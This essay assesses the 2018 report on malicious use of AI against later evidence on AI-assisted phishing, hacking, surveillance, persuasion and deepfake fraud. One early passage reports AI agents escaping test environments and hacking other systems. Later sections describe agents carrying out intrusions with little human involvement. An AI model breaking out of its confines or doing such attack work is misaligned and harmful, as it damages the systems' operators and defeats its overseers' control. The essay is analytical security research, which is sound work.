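# The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018): the report's claims about expanded, new and altered threats

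## The report, its scope and its argument

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) against other people. They argued that progress in AI would change security threats in three ways unless defences kept up. More people could carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more victims. Attacks that no human could manage would become possible. The typical attack would also become more effective, better aimed, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Earlier work on misuse had dealt mostly with unintended harm, such as biased algorithms, and the researchers believed that nobody had yet analysed deliberate misuse as a whole.

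The project began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. It was co-chaired by Miles Brundage of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which study large-scale risks. According to the Cambridge centre, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, and the topics ranged from automated hacking and targeted propaganda to autonomous weapons and the ownership of advanced AI. The organisers had planned to turn the results into a research agenda. Cussins (2018) writes in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that months of further research followed, and that a draft was circulated to the participants and outside experts. The published report still contains a research agenda, but it comes after a general argument, a set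 of invented scenarios and a survey of existing defences.

The authors came from 14 institutions. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Helen Toner worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker; Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, a think-tank. Hyrum Anderson, of the security company Endgame, had run experiments, cited in the report, on getting malicious software past detectors. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Amodei last. He is now chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic.

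### What counts as malicious use

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely", as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They sort threats by what the attacker damages. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns people and physical infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to debate public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out broadly just policies by legitimate means. The domains overlap. For example, hacking a driverless car and crashing it is a digital attack with a physical result.

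The report's definition of "malicious" use is hardest to apply to political security. Most people will agree that a stolen password is a breach, but whether a surveillance system protects the public or represses it depends on who runs it and why. The report acknowledges that the same tools can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. A government that calls its monitoring law enforcement would reject the label "malicious", and the definition offers no neutral way to settle the disagreement.

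*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technology that existed in early 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It concentrates on machine learning, in which a system improves at a task through experience. It considers only threats from an individual or organisation that deploys AI, or compromises someone else's AI, to undermine another party's security. It therefore excludes accidents, which belong to the separate field of AI safety, and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. It also excludes harm between parties who wish each other no ill, for instance when competing developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The report calls these excluded dangers "real, important, and urgent".

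Events in 2026 tested this boundary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. For the operators of the hacked systems, this was a breach of digital security like any other, but it was not malicious use under the 2018 definition because no user had meant harm. An AI agent's own aim would not count, since the definition covers only the aims of individuals and organisations.

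In the vocabulary of 2018, the escapes were accidents. The report describes its subject as the intentional use of AI to achieve outcomes that are harmful "from the victim's point of view", and "to achieve" implies a purpose. The companies ran their agents intentionally, and the victims presumably did not welcome the result, but the companies did not run the agents to bring it about.

This answer is workable but uncomfortable, because the traces of an intrusion may look the same whether a criminal ordered it or an agent took the step on its own. A victim therefore cannot classify the attack without finding out what the operator wanted. Such a case could also easily become malicious use, for example if an outsider learned that an agent tended to break out of its confines and steered it towards a bank. The outsider would be exploiting a weakness that the report lists, namely flaws in the goals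 that designers give to autonomous systems. The 2026 escapes are therefore evidence of what AI agents can do, but not examples of the misuse that the report predicted.

### Six properties and three effects

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* bases its argument on six properties of AI. One is that AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software can help attackers and defenders alike, and a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. The report infers that researchers may be unable to avoid harmful applications simply by choosing harmless projects.

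AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable, as the report defines those terms. An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a human could. A scalable one can do many more instances of the task if its owner adds computing power or makes copies. Face recognition is both, because a single trained system can watch many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human watchers. This definition of efficiency excludes the cost of training. In 2018 people still learned most tasks from far less data than machines needed, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who obtains a trained system.

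AI can also exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go. According to the report, there is no principled reason to treat human performance as the ceiling for other tasks, including harmful ones. AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because a killer who sends an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene or look at the victim. New developments spread quickly because researchers publish papers and often code, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, although hardware remains harder to get. Finally, AI systems have unsolved weaknesses. An attacker can craft inputs that a system misjudges (adversarial examples) or plant misleading data for it to learn from (data poisoning).

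The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence bases its case for expanded threats mostly on economics. Efficient AI systems reduce the resources an attack requires, so more people can carry one out, and the rapid spread of these systems gives them access. Scalable systems let existing attackers strike more often. Attackers may also choose different victims, because a target who was not worth a day of skilled preparation may be worth a few seconds of computing. The report's recurring example is spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a deceptive message to one person.

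The report also makes a psychological argument that people may be more willing to attack if they expect to stay anonymous and to feel less for the victim. It cites military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and who frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This link is weaker than the one about cost. The operators' trauma is evidence that killing from a distance still hurts the person who does it, but it provides little evidence of how many would-be attackers currently hold back for fear of that hurt.

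New threats arise in two ways. First, AI systems that exceed human ability can do things that no person or team could, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm. Second, defenders who adopt AI also take on its unsolved weaknesses, and an attacker may not need any AI of their own to exploit them.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence argues that AI could alter threats by making the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks less sharp. Generic phishing reaches many people but fools very few, while tailored messages work better but take too much labour to send in bulk. AI could do the tailoring, and could also pick out victims who are rich or belong to a particular political group. The report adds that greater anonymity makes attacks harder to trace, and it expects more attacks to exploit AI's weaknesses as its use spreads.

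| Property of AI | Expanded threats | New threats | Altered threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Background | Background | Background |
| Efficient and scalable | Cheaper and more frequent attacks, more targets | | More effective, more finely targeted |
| Able to exceed human ability | | Attacks impractical for humans | More effective |
| Increases anonymity and distance | More people willing to attack | | Harder to attribute |
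| Spreads quickly | More people able to attack | | |
| Has unsolved weaknesses | | Attacks on defenders' AI | More attacks that exploit AI systems |

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence raises AI's dual-use nature before deriving the three kinds of threat, to answer the objection that researchers could just decline to build the dangerous parts. None of the three derivations mentions dual use.

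The report's claims about expanded and altered threats need different evidence, because the first is about the number of attacks and the second is about the proportions of different kinds. If criminals sent ten times as many tailored messages and ten times as many generic ones, the threat would have expanded but its typical character would be the same. Brundage and colleagues give a rise in spear phishing relative to other phishing as an example of the change in character they expect. Counts of AI-assisted attacks, however large, cannot establish such a shift on their own.

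The argument seems least secure where it moves from unsolved weaknesses in AI systems to more attacks on them. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence says that this increase "follows directly" from the weaknesses and from the growing use of AI, but these only create an opportunity for attack. Attackers will leave AI systems alone for as long as ordinary software and careless users offer an easier way in.

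The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence acknowledges that AI is not the only thing that expands threats. Cheap hobby drones had let the Islamic State launch attacks from the air without AI, so a rise in drone attacks is not by itself evidence that AI has expanded the threat.

### Reception and criticism

According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, hundreds of news providers covered the report, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. The page also lists praise from Rory Stewart, a UK justice minister, Major General Mick Ryan of the Australian Defence College and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The publicity was more dramatic than the report. In *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's press office wrote of a "clear and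 present danger" and of the coming decade, and the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years, while the report looked only five years ahead.

The report had less influence on Parliament than Haydn Belfield, one of its 26 authors, suggests. He writes in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that it "was featured in" the work of the House of Lords committee on AI. The committee's *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, has a section on criminal misuse that covers much of the same ground, including adversarial examples and the sabotage of training data. But that section never names the report, and for AI-driven spear phishing it cites written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute. The committee did reach a similar conclusion, recommending that universities and research councils refuse money to AI researchers who could not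 show how others might misuse the work and what they would do to prevent it.

Both documents also cite a poll from the 2017 Black Hat security conference, one of the few sources of figures on the subject at the time, but they report its result differently. In the 2018 report, 62% is the share of respondents who expected attackers to use AI within the next 12 months, while in the Lords' version it is the share who believed hackers were already using machine learning.

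Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report overstated the danger. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, Kolochenko saw no substantial AI-driven risk to digital security for at least five years. Kolochenko said that criminals already used simple machine learning, but only as an "auxiliary accelerator", and that their attacks succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. Developing AI, Kolochenko argued, also took long and expensive investment that criminals could not afford. That argument holds if attackers must pay for development themselves, but Brundage and colleagues assumed that they could copy what others publish, in which case somebody else bears the expense. The five-year timeframe makes Kolochenko's statement a useful rival forecast for the same period.

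The analyst Jon Collins made a more basic criticism in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), an article for the technology site GigaOm. He observed that security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact. The report gives neither and only describes threats as "plausible". Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* soon quoted Collins's article.

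For example, an attack with a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage carries the same expected loss, £10 million, as one with a 50% chance of causing £20 million. An attack with a 1% chance of causing £20 million carries an expected loss of £200,000. All three are plausible, but a minister with a fixed budget needs to tell them apart, and the report does not help with that. Collins did not want to discard the report and found "some good, if incomplete thinking" in it, but he regarded it as an unscientific work in progress.

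The report anticipated part of this criticism, saying that its scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", that some might prove technically impossible within five years and that others might never happen even if they were possible. This is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it does not cover the general claims that progress in AI "will" expand, introduce and alter threats. The subtitle also includes the word "forecasting". Any single probability would be shaky because attackers adapt to whatever defenders do, but Collins was right on this point, since the report could have given estimates for a stated level of defence.

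### How to score the predictions

The report gives no probabilities, so readers cannot check its calibration as they could for a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days given a 70% chance. A claim that something is "plausible" can hardly be proved wrong. Readers can still judge, for each claim, whether the predicted change happened and whether AI caused it.

The report also makes its general claims only "absent the development of adequate defenses". A careless defender of the report could use this condition to explain away any failure, by saying that defences must have been adequate if attacks did not rise. A fair test would therefore check whether attackers took up AI and whether their costs fell or their reach grew, as well as how much damage they did. If they took up AI and gained in either way, that would support the argument even if good filters stopped most of the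 extra attacks. If attackers faced weak defences and had AI tools but did not use them, that would count against it.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence provides a helpful baseline for digital attacks. It reports no known, publicly documented evidence of an AI-based attack as of early 2018, only demonstrations by security researchers. It adds that investigators might struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation, so some attacks may have gone unrecognised. Still, any well-documented case since then is a change from that baseline.

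The report's five-year window closed in February 2023. It applied to the technology, which had to exist or look plausible within that period. The report set no date by which attacks had to become common, though it said the attacks it described were likely to come "soon". Evidence from 2023 to 2026 can therefore show that the report was right about how AI would change attacks, but not about when. Kolochenko's counter-forecast ran out at about the same time, so later attacks do not refute it.

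The report's scenarios should not be read too strictly as predictions. In one, a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb slips in among a finance ministry's own robots, recognises the minister by sight and explodes. The story illustrates how terrorists might repurpose commercial AI systems, so the absence of such an assassination would not count against the report. Equally, a real attack that resembled a scenario would be weak evidence for the report's claims if a person had steered the machine by remote control.

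## Expanded and altered threats: cheaper attacks, better targeted and harder to trace

Making attacks cheaper to tailor can both expand and alter threats, though Brundage and colleagues present these as separate effects. Attackers can go after people they used to ignore, which increases the number of attacks. They can also send tailored messages to people who used to get generic ones, which makes the typical attack better targeted.

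### What cheap tailoring does to the sums

A victim's value is what the attacker gains if the victim falls for the attack. An attack is profitable, on average, when that value multiplied by the success rate exceeds the attack's cost, so the break-even value is the cost divided by the success rate. The 2018 report gives no prices, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Message | Cost | Success rate | Pays if the victim is worth more than | Expected profit from a $200 victim |
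|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | $30 | 10% | $300 | –$10 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.10 | 10% | $1 | $19.90 |
| Bulk mail | $0.001 | 0.001% | $100 | $0.001 |

Without AI, a criminal facing these prices ignores anyone worth less than $100, sends bulk mail to people worth between $100 and $300, and writes by hand only to people worth more. With AI, everyone worth more than $1 gets a tailored message. This expands the threat to new victims, those worth between $1 and $100. It also alters the threat to people worth between $100 and $300, who used to get crude messages and now get convincing ones.

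The result doesn't depend much on the 10% success rate. If people grew so wary that only one tailored message in a thousand worked, the AI version would still break even at $100, the same as bulk mail.

"Better targeted" can mean that messages are tailored to their readers or that attackers choose their victims more carefully. The example supports only the first meaning, because the messages fit their readers more closely but the criminal is less selective about who receives them. Brundage and colleagues predicted both that attackers would become "less discriminate in their choice of targets" and that they would find it easier to single out the rich or members of a political group. Both could happen, since AI also reduces the work of researching victims, but a criminal who can easily write to everybody has less reason to choose among them.

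### Phishing

The evidence in 2018 was suggestive. Brundage and colleagues cite researchers at the security company ZeroFox, who built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to match each user's interests and got a high rate of clicks. They also cite Russian hackers who sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. At the illustrative $30 per user, that campaign would have cost about $300,000, which a state can afford but most criminals can't. At $0.10 per user, it would have cost about $1,000.

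Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024) ran a direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. The share who clicked the link was 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

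The experiment shows that automated tailoring gets far more clicks than generic mail, and the cost argument depends only on that. It doesn't show that AI and experts are equally good, because with about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The volunteers' click rates are also a poor guide to what criminals would earn, because real messages must first get past spam filters, and someone who clicks may still not lose any money.

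A more serious objection is that writing messages was never the criminals' main constraint. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that bank fraud was limited by the difficulty of getting the money out rather than by the supply of stolen passwords. Banks can reverse transfers, so thieves need "mules", who receive the stolen money in their accounts and pass it on in a form that nobody can recall.

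To include this objection in the calculation, suppose that each successful theft costs a further $1,000 to turn into cash. When AI replaces the human writer, the break-even value for a tailored message then falls only from $1,300 to $1,001. If cashing out costs $50, it falls from $350 to $51, a much larger proportional drop. Cheap writing should therefore help most where the attacker has little to pay after the victim is fooled. Spies are the clearest case, since they want information and have no money to launder. It should also help in frauds where talking to the victim is most of the work.

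Reported cases loosely fit this pattern. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of attacks in which the attackers used or probably used AI, lists as confirmed a January 2025 case in which APT42, an Iranian espionage group, used Google's Gemini for phishing, and a romance fraud from Cambodia that used ChatGPT. Romance frauds may require weeks of conversation, so labour is a large part of their cost.

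These cases show that attackers find AI worth using, but not how much they earn from it. Brundage and colleagues expected tailored messages to make up a growing share of all phishing. Neither the cases nor the experiment measures that share, so the predicted rise remains unproven, even though the mechanism works and attackers have adopted it.

### Hacking

There is much more evidence on hacking. In 2018, there were no publicly documented AI-based attacks. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023.

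| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, runs the ledger. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explains that he wanted to know how much attackers were really using AI. He grades the evidence for each of the 289 entries, with 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. A "strong" grade means that a credible security company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. Of the 289 entries, 201 had only one independent publisher each.

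The ledger counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators knowing what to look for and journalists learning that such stories sell. It counts an attempt to clone one executive's voice the same as a campaign against hundreds of organisations, as a single entry. There is also no count of attacks without AI for comparison. Because the ledger begins in 2023, it can't be used to check whether the 62% in the Black Hat poll were right to expect AI attacks within a year.

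The right-hand column shows that the share of reports in which AI carried out the attack rose from none in 2024 to 45% in 2026. Publicity is a less likely explanation for this rise, because it would produce more reports of every kind and would not obviously change the share. Reporters may prefer dramatic cases, which would inflate the share somewhat, but the change is large, and government agencies and companies describe the same trend.

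Google's analysts found that attackers had begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they also found the first operation they had seen turn newly released software fixes into working attacks with no human involved. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in the same month. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of them succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Five voluntarily reported cases are a poor guide to the total, but they show that the attacks were reaching small and medium-sized companies as well as governments.

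On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a shift towards "largely automated" attacks on organisations around the world. The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order told it to, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). "Largely" is accurate because people still chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns documented so far, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

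On 24 November 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the assessment that bears most directly on the 2018 argument. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had cut their costs. But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

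This closely fits the definition of an expanded threat, because the attackers used the same methods against the same kinds of flaw, but more often and against more organisations. It gives little support to the claim that AI would introduce new attacks. It also partly supports Ilia Kolochenko, the critic who argued in 2018 that attacks succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. That was still true in 2026, but AI had made the neglect more dangerous, because an attacker could now find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

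The NCSC had predicted this pattern. In an earlier forecast, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, it said AI was "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". Unlike the 2018 report's claim, that forecast has both a date and a stated degree of confidence.

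The timing of the rise in attacks is less clear. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

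These statements can all be true. If hackers used AI for work they previously did themselves, AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total number of attacks stayed level, and the threat would not have expanded. Google's figures are evidence against this explanation. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 22 "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws for which no fix yet existed, in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. However, this is only one month of data, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 22 flaws were exploited using AI.

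#### More attackers, or busier ones?

The strongest evidence that the threat expanded concerns the number of targets. The Hacker News, citing findings from Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, reports that one Chinese state-aligned group used AI agents to try to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, and that a China-based group targeted more than 200.

The evidence that there are more attackers is weaker. In a November alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI warned that one widely available AI hacking framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that how well users could organise the AI's work separated high-risk from low-risk users, while technical skill no longer did. The ledger includes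 a confirmed case of a novice who built malicious software in 2025.

The NCSC, however, thought the AI frameworks offered only what a typical attacker could already get. This is compatible with the FBI's warning, since a tool that brings beginners up to that level still adds to the number of attackers. But established groups ran the best-documented large campaigns, so the evidence that AI has made existing attackers more active is stronger than the evidence that it has created new ones.

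#### Were the attacks better aimed?

The hacking evidence fits the altered-threat claim less well. The China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations planted malicious software at nine of them, fewer than 5%. Its targets included foreign ministries, so it had not chosen them at random, but the campaign relied on breadth. AI agents do adapt their methods to each system's responses, which is a kind of tailoring. Like the cheap phishing message in the example above, they can closely fit an attack to each victim with little need to be selective.

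Google's analysts wrote that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC likewise found their activity noisy and easy to detect. Google's analysts expected the attacks to become stealthier as the tools improved, while the NCSC warned only that they might be harder to detect if future frameworks were designed mainly for stealth. The most striking change by late 2026 was that the typical attack needed much less human attention while it was under way. The 2018 report did not include this in its list of four changes.

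The NCSC's assessment of old weaknesses may also soon be out of date. On 1 December the agency warned of a major step up in AI's hacking ability after two models solved the hardest test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Success on a test range is weaker evidence than a successful attack on a defended company, but criminals may soon be able to exploit unfamiliar flaws too.

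### Surveillance, propaganda and persuasion

In political security, the argument about cost applies first to governments that spy on their own people. Brundage and colleagues observed that many authoritarian states could already gather data on most citizens but could not afford to use it. AI could identify the likely leaders of a protest movement from a network of contacts, or select the few video clips that a human officer should watch.

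Cheap surveillance may serve a government that wants to frighten its critics even if most of the people it flags are innocent. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a man who plans a protest is arrested at work after a "predictive civil disruption system" flags him, and the officer cites its "99.9% accuracy". If a country of ten million contains 100 dangerous people and the system judges 99.9% of people correctly, it will flag nearly all of the 100 along with about 10,000 harmless people, so 99% of those it flags will be innocent.

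Documented cases show intent more clearly than effect. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI described banning accounts, apparently from China, that used ChatGPT for help with code and sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. OpenAI could not verify this, and sales pitches are weak evidence of what a product does.

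Propaganda raises a similar problem, because generated text makes it cheaper to produce but not necessarily more influential. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used OpenAI's models to write posts and comments. OpenAI found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased any campaign's audience. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the finding is plausible, because fake accounts mostly lack readers and posting more text doesn't attract them. Brundage and colleagues had themselves written that it was unclear how much political bots shaped opinion.

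Experiments avoid the shortage of readers by paying participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and the models changed opinions. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect than either. The most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

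That result counts against the 2018 report's expectation that AI would let groups send "precisely the right message at precisely the right time" to those most open to it. AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying many arguments and claims, and much the same ones work on everyone. Here the report's claim that AI would expand existing threats holds up better than its claim about fine targeting.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in a setting closer to a real election in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is a sizeable effect for a single conversation, but the participants had agreed to have it, and most voters would not seek out a chatbot that argued for the other side. If 1% of voters did,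 and each moved by four points, the average across all voters would shift by 0.04 points, and that would be a shift in stated preference, not in votes.

A campaign can produce far more text than before, and a chatbot can change the mind of someone who listens to it. Neither finding shows that covert use of AI has changed the result of an election, because a campaign still has to get people's attention, and generating text does not make that easier.

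### Who did it?

Brundage and colleagues expected it to become harder to establish who carried out an attack, because attackers could reach their victims through AI instead of directly. Many of the cases from 2026 seem to fit this prediction. Swiss officials did not know who was behind their five attacks, and the FBI named nobody in its December warning. But investigators often failed to identify hackers before AI, so an unknown attacker is not evidence that AI made the attack harder to trace.

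A better example comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It has an entry on North Korean operatives who reportedly used AI-assisted identity fraud to gain access to Western companies as remote IT workers. They used AI to disguise themselves, and the attack depended on that disguise. The case still does not fit the 2018 argument neatly, because AI gave the operatives false identities but they still had to take part in the attack themselves.

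AI has also exposed attackers, which the 2018 report's argument about anonymity did not consider. Someone who uses a hosted AI service sends every instruction to a company that can record it. In 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believed to be linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against roughly 30 targets. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude reportedly carried out 80–90% of the intrusion work before Anthropic detected and blocked the operation. Anthropic could see the work that the group delegated to Claude, whereas a hacker doing the same work by hand would have left no such record with an outside company.

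Attackers can avoid this by running a model on their own machines or by using someone else's account. The NCSC's November post mentioned cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The resellers' customers leave records, but under the wrong name. Running one's own system has risks too. Google's analysts learned of the fully automated operation because its server was exposed to the internet. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, which suggest who the operator was but don't prove it, because comments are easy to fake.

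Microsoft and CrowdStrike also tied the two large Chinese campaigns to groups they already tracked, so automation had not made those groups anonymous. These cases don't show how often AI helps attackers avoid identification, because successful attributions get published, while an attacker whom AI hid perfectly would be missing from the catalogues or listed as unknown. The effect probably depends on where the AI runs, since a company that hosts a model can give investigators evidence they never had before, which they don't get when attackers run a model privately.

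## New threats: attacks beyond human ability and attacks on AI systems

Brundage and colleagues expected new threats from attacks beyond human ability and from attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems. It is easy to mistake a cheaper attack for a new one. If an attacker with plenty of money and skilled staff could carry out the attack without AI, then AI has only made it cheaper. Spear phishing is not new by this standard, because con artists can write the messages by hand. Similarly, an attack on an AI system is new if the same trick would not have fooled a person doing the system's job.

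### Faked voices and video in fraud

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues saw "no obvious reason" why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, unless someone built special authentication. A fraudster can succeed with a less convincing fake, because it only has to fool someone on a phone or video call for a few minutes.

The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in 2024 to such a call. A finance employee authorised the payment after a video meeting in which every other participant was synthetic (Raza, 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed*). According to press accounts at the time, the employee had been suspicious of the email that started the fraud, but seeing familiar faces on the call removed the doubt.

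The Arup fraud added one new and decisive step to an old scheme by using AI to imitate the victim's colleagues on screen. Criminals posed as company bosses long before AI, but money alone would not have bought them actors who could pass for people the victim knew. With $25 million at stake, they could have paid for a great deal of labour, so AI mattered more because it made the impersonation possible than because it saved labour.

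Most recorded losses look different. The 2025 report from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was the first to include a section on AI, which listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The table combines AI-related losses from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press summary of that report, with total losses from IC3.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
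|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment | about $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| All reported cybercrime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

In business email compromise, a thief poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. In "distress" scams, which cost victims just over $5 million, the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Even if every AI-related case of these two scams had involved a cloned voice, together they would make up only about 4% of the $893 million. Investment fraud, which makes up 71%, is mostly familiar fraud on a larger scale. According to SecureWorld, criminals used AI to hold thousands of personal conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

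These figures are minimums because the FBI relies on victims to notice that AI was used. Someone fooled by a perfect voice clone may report an ordinary theft, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from the count. Still, Raza states that reported losses from synthetic media run into the billions, which is well above the FBI's count for 2025.

### Fabricated media in elections

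One of the political scenarios in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) involves realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Brundage and colleagues also expected good forgeries to make it easier for people to deny genuine recordings.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice. The political consultant who commissioned them claimed he was trying to warn people about AI, and regulators fined him $6 million. But Michigan Public (2024) reported at the end of that year that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes had not really arrived. Raza likewise found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024. That finding covers only video, and the most-cited possible exception is an audio recording that appeared to feature the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka. It was released in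 September 2023, during the media silence before the vote. Šimečka's party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of its cases involved no deception. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. It also argued that the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to replicate without AI. If so, most election deepfakes were not new attacks, since an editor with ordinary software could have misled the same voters.

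Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts made around polling day, because collections of notable cases can't show how many people saw them. The detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. In validation, it missed about 22% of fakes and wrongly flagged just under 1% of real images, and correcting for both errors raises the estimate to about 6.6%. On X, deepfakes drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Realistic fabricated scenes were rare but drew more views than most other political fakes, so one convincing image could matter more than these averages suggest.

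American campaigns have since adopted the technology. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from a sample of 12,977 candidates and found that AI-generated material rose significantly between 2023 and 2025 and was often undisclosed. The measure includes ordinary campaign copy, so it shows how much campaigns use AI, not how much they use it to deceive. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gives the count for the 2026 midterms as of early October.

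After the vote, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements seem to have achieved little. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence, since fakes could have reduced his vote without changing the result, but it is consistent with the findings from 2024 and from Canada.

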